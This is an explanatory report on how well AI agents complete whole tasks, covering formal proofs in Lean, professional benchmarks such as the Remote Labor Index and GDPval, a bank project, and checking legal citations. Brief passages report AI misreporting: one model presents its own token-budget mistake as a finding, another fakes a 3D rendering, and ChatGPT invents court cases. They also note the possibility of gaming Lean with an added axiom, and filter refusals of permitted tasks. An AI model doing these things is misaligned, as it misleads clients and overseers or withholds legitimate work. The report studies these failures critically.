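The agents followed a 1995 exposition by three mathematicians and did not have to discover the argument themselves, Buzzard notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project, and only about 7 percent of the finished code (excluding boilerplate) came from those attempts, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明* (2026). The work recovered after the project moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators had designed. It links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent can see what is ready to prove.

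Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. An agent could also add the conclusion as an axiom, and Lean would accept the proof. Anthropic therefore confirmed that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was identical to the one in Lean's main mathematics library and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. This was feasible because the theorem can be stated in one line and somebody had already written that statement in Lean.

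Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, without human steering or Prove2Me. They used a third as many output tokens as the first run and wrote a proof one seventh as long. Their speed is less surprising given what they started with: 60 exact statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the first run. Engineers also had to give each agent its own virtual machine, because more than half of the runs with 100 agents on a shared machine had run out of memory or other resources. Even so, the agents no longer needed the day-to-day direction that the researcher had given the September project two months earlier.

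### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians proved that a list of these groups is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Formalizing just one part of the proof, the Feit–Thompson theorem, took 15 people six years, according to 韩 (2026). That Chinese report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, dated September 3, describes a university team that was using AI to formalize more of the proof. A member of the team said that the complete job was still a very long way off.

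Less than eight weeks later, Axiom Math announced that it had finished the formalization. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematics, and shows the initial blueprint of the proof that they gave the agents. If all 31 had worked all 24 days, the total would be about two person-years, compared with up to 90 for the Feit–Thompson theorem alone. That total excludes any earlier preparation, but the difference is too large for preparation to explain.

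The published proof contained errors, and Axiom had to depart from it in 34 noteworthy places. In one case, a published argument for a major theorem had a problem that required a different route. Most of the other errors were minor, such as typos and missing conditions. Readers who know the subject tend to correct these without noticing, but Lean rejects them.

### Why a complete check lets agents finish

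A fast automatic check can make an unreliable agent useful. If an agent gets a function right once in ten attempts, it will need ten attempts on average. A program that checks each one in five seconds will finish in less than a minute, but a developer would need more than three hours if each check took her 20 minutes, and she would do better to write the function herself.

The check also has to be complete. Suppose the agent is still right one time in ten, but the test passes 5 percent of wrong attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, all 100 correct ones pass, along with 45 of the 900 wrong ones. An agent that stops at the first pass will deliver a wrong answer 31 percent of the time, even if it isn't trying to cheat. If the agent is right half the time, the same test passes 500 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, so fewer than 5 percent of its deliveries are wrong. Better agents can therefore use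 weaker tests, unless the tests are based on the same misunderstandings as the agents' work.

Agents are helped by being able to divide games and proofs into thousands of small pieces that a computer can check separately. These checks catch an error in one function or lemma before it ruins later steps. A person could also hand a difficult piece to another agent, or a stronger model, without redoing the rest.

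However, repeated attempts can't replace ability. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of challenges in analyzing compiled programs without their source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent on the first attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96 percent, so the model must have kept failing at the same challenges. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four, leaving very little for a person to do.

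### Copies of office and design programs

According to Koebler, "mostly functional" AI-written copies of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office were spreading online in October 2026. Each copy has its own code, so its bytes won't match the original's, and its developers can compare only what the two programs do.

An agent could still check much of a copy against the original program. It could open 10,000 spreadsheets in both and compare every calculated cell, or apply the same filter to the same photograph and compare the pixels. But this tests only the files that someone thought to include, and a company whose accounts depend on a macro from 2009 may be the first to find out whether the copy can run it. The comparison also can't show whether the copy is secure, whether people find it pleasant to use, or whether anyone will repair it when a file format changes. A copy can look good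 and still be far from complete, as Heumann's game was in its first month.

Some users may not need a complete copy. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that it was becoming very easy to recreate the functionality one wants. Someone who only crops photographs can treat the program as finished despite its missing features, but a publisher with twenty years of old design files needs those features.

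### One engineer in place of four

*One Developer Is All You Need* describes a more typical company project, with no original to copy or theorem to prove. In August and September 2025, one engineer at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, used four AI agents to build a digital signature service for people without an account. The bank had planned the work for four people over six sprints, or about 18 weeks. The engineer delivered all five features in nine weeks.

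The engineer supervised one agent that worked out requirements and another that wrote detailed specifications, and reviewed everything that a third wrote for the business rules and the screens. A fourth agent worked alone on infrastructure and routine connections. The engineer accepted 90 percent of the AI's code at the first review with at most minor changes. All 113 integration tests passed, but this was required for release, so it isn't a measure of quality. Final validation turned up one defect, in accessibility, and nobody found another after release.

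People kept control of the final steps. They tested performance, inspected the screens and approved each release, and an accessibility specialist signed off on every feature. A piece of work took between 15 and 20 days from start to finish, and this did not get shorter as the engineer's output rose, because it depended on approvals and handovers rather than coding speed. The project was faster mainly because one person no longer had to wait for colleagues in other roles, so questions that used to take days of scheduling took minutes.

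The claim that the time fell by half is based on a comparison with the plan. The paper also reports that four-person teams had previously delivered four or five features in four sprints. At that rate, five features would take four to five sprints, so finishing in three saves 25 to 40 percent of the time. The saving in labor is still very large, at nine weeks of one engineer's time instead of 48 to 60, though this doesn't count the time of the specialists who approved the work.

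This is one project, and the engineer co-wrote the paper. Nobody outside the bank audited the figures, and there was no parallel team for comparison. The engineer had eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's systems, and could recognize when an agent had broken an unwritten rule. Specifications fell short most often because older systems behaved in undocumented ways, and correcting the resulting code took longer than writing a fuller specification would have. If that engineer had left, nobody else would have understood the product. The paper therefore suggests that two engineers and a part-time product specialist would be safer, but it did not test this arrangement. However, the agents used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do more.

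### Can more work become checkable?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organizations will determine how quickly it has an effect. The bank's experience fits this view, since most of the time saved came from reorganizing the work, and approvals limited further savings. The experience with AI reviewers fits it too, since they are already common but companies still have a backlog of pull requests.

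Others expect the boundary between the two kinds of task to move. Supporters of specification-driven development, the method that the bank's engineer used, want people to write requirements and acceptance tests precisely enough for an agent to work until it meets them. Heumann's project is some evidence that this can work. The task had gone badly wrong under an AI reviewer, but agents could largely finish it once they had an automatic check. The check may not be the only reason, because Heumann also varied the models and went from four agents in the first month to 17. TechSpot argues that the same approach suits any job in which people can compare old and new outputs, such as replacing the programs that banks run overnight.

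Each view may be right about a different kind of work. A company that replaces an old program can check the new one against it, and much commercial software is old. If the dental company moved its scheduling code to a new language, agents could run years of past appointments through both versions and investigate every difference. The text reminders were new, so there was nothing to compare them with, and someone had to decide that a mother of three should get one message.

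Agents could reduce this part of the work too, by asking about siblings before they start. A company could measure whether they do by recording how long its staff spend on specifications and acceptance tests, and how often features that pass those tests still need changes once customers use them. If both fell with each new model, agents would be taking over more of this work. If specifications took longer as coding got faster, people would still be making much the same decisions, only earlier in the project.

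## How AI does on whole tasks from other occupations

Most occupations have nothing like a compiler or an automatic test, so researchers who test AI in them usually have someone judge the finished work. They have done this with charts, legal questions, animated advertisements and a design for an engagement ring. In 2026 the best scores on five such tests ranged from 19 to 76 percent. The tests differ in difficulty and also in what they count as success.

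### Three ways to score one report

Suppose the dental company wants to know whether its text reminders reduce missed appointments, and asks both an analyst and an AI agent for a short report. The agent's report reads well and has attractive charts, but it counts cancelled visits as missed ones, so its main number is wrong.

An evaluator could show both reports to an expert and ask which is better. If the expert doesn't recalculate anything, she may well prefer the agent's. The evaluator could also use a checklist, often called a rubric, and record the share of items the report meets. If only one of 20 items concerns cancelled visits, the agent scores 95 percent. Or the evaluator could ask whether the manager would accept the report as it stands. The manager wouldn't, because she needs the number to decide whether to keep the reminders.

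The analyst's report could instead look plain, skip several items on the list and lose the comparison, but still be accepted by the manager because it gets the number right. A report can also win a comparison only because the other one was worse.

Checklist scores also tend to be much higher than the share of tasks an agent fully completes. On Agents' Last Exam, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0 percent of the tasks but had an average score of 42.8 percent, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. The chances multiply as they did for the twenty-step feature, so an agent with an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each of ten items would meet all ten 1.3 percent of the time. That share would be higher if failures clustered in the same tasks, but the average score isn't enough to calculate how much higher.

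### Eleven tasks at an employee's standard

Epoch AI used a checklist to test whether AI could do its staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho had tried to hand his job over to AI agents, as described in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The agents failed every task, though Ho did not expect them to still fail every task at the end of the decade.

The larger study followed in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research project design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

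Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, produced work that met an average of 65 percent of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 percent doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to that point, because the models may have met the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

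In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent could make this mistake and still earn credit for running the experiment and writing it up clearly, but anyone who trusted the write-up would believe something false. Someone would have to run the experiment again to fix the mistake, not just correct the text.

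Fable 5.1 failed at the graphic design task in a less obvious way. It received many samples of Epoch's style but still crammed so much information into a graph that the graph communicated poorly. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Deciding what to leave out is hard to learn from finished charts because they don't show what the designer rejected.

Epoch's researchers dropped basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work. This is sensible, but if Epoch removes each task once AI can do it, later average scores will cover only the tasks AI can't yet do, even as the list of those tasks gets shorter.

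*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a November retest of six models. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index of general AI capability.

Epoch doesn't sell AI models, so it has less commercial stake in the results than some other testers, although its staff were setting the standard for their own jobs. A more serious limitation is that 11 tasks from one research group are weak evidence about other employers. Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. Managers send back employees' first drafts too, though, and the test was strict in that the models didn't get to revise theirs, as an employee would.

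### Freelance projects as a client would judge them

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) scores AI on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on Upwork. Together, the projects span 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, one of the test's two builders. A few long projects raise the averages to 29 hours and about $600.

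An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human evaluators then compare it with what the freelancer delivered. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. The builders describe such work as acceptable to a paying client. But a client might also accept something slightly worse than the freelancer's version, especially at a lower price, so the automation rate could understate how much of the agent's work clients would accept.

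The scores have risen quickly. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects:

| Date | Best result | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

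The best agent now succeeds at two in five projects on this test, a year after agents failed at almost all of them. The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the autumn result comes from Scale Labs, whose ranking had GPT-6 Astra one project behind Opus 5.5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the newest result, which is from Anthropic's comparison at the launch of Fable 5.2 on November 9.

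Better test conditions account for some of the increase. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. The models also improved. Even with a longer time limit and more software, a Claude model had scored only 4 percent, so those two changes alone did not produce the later gains.

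Acceptable results may have been expensive. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it had always spent that much, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, counting the failures, which is more than the average client had paid a freelancer. With the same spending per project and Fable 5.2's success rate, each would cost about $360. Neither figure includes paying someone to check which results are acceptable.

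Evaluating the work can be difficult. One client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had faked it with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to be rendered from was crude and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have been fooled. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but a close look showed that the prongs holding the stone were carelessly made.

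The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match their overall results on four older models. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress. The center's explanation is that the judge scored the work too highly because judging requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which agents do poorly. A company that asked one agent to do such work and another to approve it could have the same problem.

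The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which built the test, both have an interest in its results. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, and rapid automation supports its case for preparing. Scale AI sells data and testing to AI developers, who buy more of both when a test exposes a weakness. The two organizations would therefore benefit from opposite results. The test also uses real projects and compares AI's work with a freelancer's actual work, which leaves less room for either interest to affect the result.

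### Why one test gave 74 percent and another 4

In February 2026, the best score was 4 percent on the RLI and 74 percent on OpenAI's test GDPval. GDPval has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations in nine large American industries. Experienced professionals devised the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm compiles a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes.

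Other professionals then compare the AI's work with a human expert's and choose the better one or declare a tie. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, the best model won or tied just under half the time. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74 percent of the time (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties), so the judges preferred the human's work in about a quarter of cases.

Both tests count the cases in which AI does at least as well as a person, so the gap between 74 and 4 percent must come from the projects or the conditions, not the scoring method. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that GDPval gives AI detailed instructions, while real freelance briefs leave more unsaid. This may explain part of the gap, though reviewers also checked the RLI briefs for completeness, according to Brand and Burnham, who put more weight on the length of the projects and on AI's weakness with images,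 sound and video. The Center for AI Safety later found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so length now looks like a poor explanation. The type of output probably matters more, since GDPval mostly requires documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle well, while the RLI includes animations, 3D models and music.

GDPval's judges may also have been easier to impress. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about what encourages the judges to evaluate work like a customer with money at stake instead of reacting to appearances. About 5 percent of the tasks gave the models an unfair advantage because they involve predicting events that have since happened, so a model can look up the outcome online.

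OpenAI sells some of the models that GDPval compares, so it benefits when they look capable of professional work. But a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, had the highest score when GDPval launched, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't design the test to favor its own models.

The 74 percent result predates several generations of models. Newer results mostly come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models with one another. In June, Fable 5 had a rating of 1,932 and Opus 4.8 had 1,890, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*. If these work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would win about 56 percent of its comparisons with Opus 4.8. That helps a customer choose between the two, but it doesn't show whether either is better than a professional.

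### How the choice of tasks moves the score

APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, with 480 tasks that take an expert about two hours each. In one, the agent has to work out whether a company's leaked data counts as personal data under European privacy law. As in a real job, the agent has to find what matters among files that include duplicates and documents about other clients. An AI system then checks the answer against a list of specific facts. An AI judge is better suited to this than to inspecting a ring, because the list already contains the right answers.

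The best model scored 30 percent in February 2026. *APEX Benchmarks*, a page run by Mercor, which built the benchmark, now lists 75.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 73.5 percent for Opus 5.5. The difference between the two models is well within the margin of error. Mercor has since released version 1.1 of the tasks, so the February and current scores may not be fully comparable, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

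Some of it could come from AI developers training on the original 480 tasks, deliberately or not, since all of them were public. Mercor has checked for this on another test, BrowseComp, which requires agents to find obscure facts online. Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6 percent on the original questions and 73.0 percent on Mercor's extended version, while GPT-6 Sol fell from 89.4 to 63.2 percent. However, the new questions may simply be harder. Mercor also has a commercial reason to show that public tests are unreliable, since it recruits experts to create training material and tests for AI companies.

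The lowest scores come from GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched on November 1. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialized data companies and cover fields in which SemiAnalysis expects AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology, finance and law. The best model at launch, Opus 5.5, scored 12 percent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4 percent.

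These scores are low partly by design. SemiAnalysis wanted a test that could still distinguish between future models, and considers it a strength that the best models fail most of it. By default, the law and finance tasks give no partial credit. Safety filters also stop some models from attempting certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, and a refusal counts as a failure. A customer who needs the work done might also count it that way, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

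Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 percent on APEX-Agents and 12 percent on GDPx, although both tests include finance and law. Any single figure for how much legal or financial work AI can do therefore depends mostly on which tasks were selected. Changes over time on the same test are more informative, and the best scores on all of these tests have risen within months.

### Does the benefit wait for acceptable work?

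Hong and colleagues use their results to explain why AI has affected the economy less than its benchmark scores might suggest. When a draft meets 65 percent of the standard, a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Once AI meets the whole standard, people will hand the task over to it, and the economic effects will grow as AI does this for more tasks.

Whether the gain really waits for the threshold depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a designer needs 60 minutes to make a chart and 5 minutes to check one made by AI. If the AI's chart isn't acceptable, she makes her own. When a share p of the AI's charts are acceptable, a chart takes her on average

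time = 5 + 60 × (1 − p)

She starts to save time when one in twelve of the AI's charts is usable. When 50 percent are usable, a chart takes her an average of 35 minutes. At 90 percent it takes 11 minutes, and at 99 percent less than 6. The savings grow steadily as the share of usable charts rises, without a sudden jump at any point. If she can repair a bad chart faster than she can make a new one, she starts saving time at an even lower share.

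Now suppose checking takes 50 minutes, as it might if someone has to go through an experiment's settings one by one. AI saves her no time until 83 percent of its attempts are acceptable. Even at 99 percent, she saves only 9 of the original 60 minutes. Almost all the gain comes when she stops checking, so the threshold argument is right here.

When she can stop checking depends on how much damage an unnoticed error would do. If the model is right 99 percent of the time, skipping the 50-minute check makes sense when a bad result would take less than about 84 hours of work to fix. At 90 percent, the limit is about 9 hours. A company might therefore stop checking charts for an internal meeting long before it stops checking the ones it publishes. Epoch began to automate its charts when the model was right most of the time.

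National figures are compatible with the threshold argument but can't confirm it. Ho noted that by early 2026, models had roughly matched experts on GDPval while the economic effects remained small. Matching people in side-by-side comparisons was evidently not enough to produce large effects. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarizes a survey in which 78 percent of firms used AI, but executives estimated that it had added only 0.2 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. They expected 0.6 points a year over the next three years. Light use of AI could explain the small effect as well as the threshold argument does.

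Freelance work should be a better place to look for AI's effects, because clients can switch to AI one project at a time. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew. AI-related projects had larger budgets, involved more work and combined skills in new ways. Clients seem to be reorganizing projects around AI even though it still can't complete most RLI projects by itself, which suggests that some effects come before AI can do whole projects. The study doesn't prove that AI caused the shift, and both companies profit if clients see AI and freelancers as a good combination.

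Hong and colleagues could test their argument by recording how many hours the staff spend on each of Epoch's 11 tasks as the scores rise. If they are right, the hours should barely change until a task's score nears 100 percent and then fall sharply. A steady decline would mean that imperfect drafts were already saving time.

### What a single brief leaves out

In all these tests, an agent gets its instructions once, works alone and hands in the result. But real clients change their minds. For example, the owner of a tree-care company who orders an animated advertisement may see the first version and realize that it should be about storm damage. A freelancer would discuss this with the owner and revise the video, and clients often rehire freelancers because those conversations went well. The RLI measures only whether the agent's final video is as good as the one the freelancer made through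 that process.

Feedback might help the agents too. A client could point out some of their failures, such as a misread brief or a missing file, in a sentence. The second agent on the RLI already does part of this by criticizing drafts, and the center found that it improved the results. Scores could therefore be higher than today's if a real client gave one round of comments, though they might be lower if the client changed the goal halfway through.

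The tests also leave out colleagues. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks are separate from a company's policies, processes and strategy. In the GDPval example, the account manager would normally know whether the customer pays late, or whether a colleague promised it a discount last month. Epoch's study comes closest to including such knowledge because it gave the models an employee's background material, but they still couldn't ask anyone a question.

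Nobody in these tests is accountable for the result either. An evaluator who misses a wrong price loses nothing, but a company that sends out a quote that is too low may have to honor it. An office worker may therefore spend longer checking an AI draft than its test score suggests.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the newest models as good as human experts at many things people do on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores would change these professions the way agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the work by hand and spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

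### How this compares with software

The gap between nearly complete work and accepted work looks much the same in software and in other occupations. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed automatic tests. On the RLI, people accepted fewer than half as many projects as the AI judge did. In both cases the automated check missed faults that people noticed, and relying on it would have made the agents' success rate look at least twice as high as it was.

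Some of the mistakes are similar too. Astra built everything on an early mistake about the token budget, much as the coding agent did when it assumed each phone number belonged to one patient. Software developers can easily catch some of these errors by running the code, and they can usually reverse a change that causes trouble. But the only way to see whether an advertisement works is to show it to people.

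Outside programming, the length of a task matters less to whether an agent succeeds. A time horizon, which rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, suits coding but not the Remote Labor Index (RLI), where success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a freelancer had needed. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A manager in these fields can't assume that an agent will do short jobs well.

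Agents can do more than programming. On Mercor's tests, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent in software engineering, slightly below its 73.5 percent in banking, consulting and law, though the software tasks may be harder. Within a single organization's work, the models in Epoch's study did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment. Many other jobs include both kinds of work. An agent could check the dimensions of a floor plan, as an architect's assistant can, but the client still has to decide whether she likes the bathroom.

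## Finishing work in law, accounting and radiology

The amount of finishing work left after AI produces a draft depends on the quality of the draft and on the consequences of any flaws left in it. A client who dislikes a bathroom design can send it back, but someone who loses a lawsuit because court staff overlooked a missing document may never find out, and a woman whose doctor missed a tumor on a scan may not learn of it for two years.

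The table compares typical work in three other professions with typical software:

| | Software | Law | Accounting | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an error | Often seconds, by running tests | Minutes to see that a cited case doesn't exist, longer to see that it doesn't support the argument | Seconds if the totals disagree, longer if a payment is in the wrong category | Sometimes years, when a missed disease appears |
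| Cost of an error | Usually a complaint and a fix | A lost case or a fine | Wrong taxes or a misled lender | Late treatment |
| Undoing it | Usually easy | Hard after a judgment | Easy until the accounts go out | Often impossible |
| Unwritten context | Why the code is the way it is | What the client knows and wants | What a payment was for | What the patient reports and the referring doctor suspects |
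| Who must sign | Whoever the company chooses | A licensed lawyer, or the person whose case it is | For an audit, a licensed accountant | A licensed doctor |

Every column has exceptions. Writing code for a pacemaker has more in common with radiology than with writing an appointment program, and a lawyer can easily correct an internal memo.

### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

When someone who has been sued doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment, which gives the other side what it asked for. Court staff are supposed to check first that the claim meets the legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year in debt collection alone, and the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default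 Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had approved. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented a judgment, and that the court should have awarded less in 10 percent.

They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. For each legal requirement, it recommends an answer and links it to a quotation or table in the case file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and let chance decide who got the assistant. Students who had it judged each requirement 25.9 percent faster and were right 6.0 percent more often. These are the approximate averages over the seven requirements:

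| | Correct decisions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 88% | 49 seconds |
| Assistant alone | 93% | |
| Student with assistant | 94% | 37 seconds |

The students improved on the assistant's answers by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so they must also have overruled some of its correct answers. If the gain is real, a person has to make 100 decisions at 37 seconds each, about an hour's work, to get one more right. That hour is worthwhile if it keeps a court from taking part of someone's wages for a debt he doesn't owe, but few software companies would spend an hour on every small bug.

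The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for a single fact, such as the date of the last payment. They could confirm the date much faster than they could find it themselves. A developer has the same advantage when an agent locates the line that causes a bug.

Court attorneys have more experience than these students and less time, so the assistant might help them by a different amount. But the unaided court was an imperfect standard, because it had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, even though six had serious defects.

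### Better drafts, with mixed effects on judgment

Legal drafting trials have found larger gains as the tools have improved. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that law students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) later tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent, a tool that looks up legal sources before it answers, both from 2024. Each of the 127 students did six tasks, including letters, memos and a contract, with two tasks done using each tool and two without AI (Michigan Law, 2025). Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks.

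AI may be less useful for finishing a good draft than for starting one. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial with about 100 law students. Those who used AI to combine source materials did that task 50 to 70 percent better. They also did better on the next task, a legal analysis that everyone wrote without AI. All the students then used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strong ones got worse. Accepting a change without thinking it through was riskier for students whose memos were already good.

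The economist David Autor and six Google researchers studied practicing lawyers rather than students, in a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that independent attorneys scored the lawyers' patent drafts without knowing who had used AI. Access to the AI tool raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. If scores follow a bell curve, the average draft written with AI at 90 days scored higher than about 65 percent of those written without it.

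On day 90, the lawyers also reviewed a patent without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who had not, according to the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Lawyers with less than seven years' experience showed no average gain, although AI had improved their drafts the most. A firm that judged junior lawyers by their AI-assisted drafts would therefore overestimate how well they could check someone else's work.

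The finding about juniors is tentative because only 24 of them did the unaided review, and just seven of those had worked without the tool. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

### Citations that nobody looked up

A lawyer has to support an argument with earlier court decisions, which AI models sometimes invent. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

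The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It listed 1,455 decisions by May 17, 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a total of 2,203 in October, apparently from the same database, including 1,264 from 2026. At that rate, courts around the world were adding about five a day.

These numbers don't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. More lawyers use AI now, and judges and opponents look harder for its mistakes. But each invented case is good evidence that someone skipped a check, since anyone with a legal database can confirm within minutes that a decision doesn't exist. Some of the people who filed these citations represented themselves and may not have had access to a legal database. *Who Checks the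 Citations?* (2026) notes that people who represent themselves often don't know that AI can invent cases.

Penalties have not stopped the practice:

- In November 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases, Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports. Ordered to provide copies, she had filed 1,395 pages of other decisions. A federal court had already fined her $7,500. The suspension also covered neglected clients and other violations that had nothing to do with AI.
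- A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Small error rates add up over a long legal brief, as they do over the steps of building a software feature. If each of 30 citations has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one is wrong, and the lawyer has to check all 30 to find any errors.

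Whoever checks a citation has to confirm both that the case exists and that it supports the point being made. In 933 of the matters that Demir counts, or 42 percent, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. To catch that, a person has to read the decision, which takes much longer than looking up its name. The two checks differ in a similar way to running a program's tests and working out whether the program does what the customer wanted.

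Software can do part of this check. Demir gave ten AI models 5,314 excerpts from court opinions and asked which of several holdings (a court's rulings on a legal question) each excerpt was citing. In 1,670 of them, the correct holding was not among the options, so the right answer was "none". The six models that write text chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those cases. The other four only assign a probability to each option, and the most cautious of them chose a wrong holding in 30 percent. But it also answered "none" 26 percent of the time when the correct holding was listed, so people would have had to check many correct citations.

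Demir could halve one model's wrong citations by accepting its answers only when a second model agreed and sending the rest to a person. Most of the models were small, cheap and given little time to reason, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

### Facts and strategy

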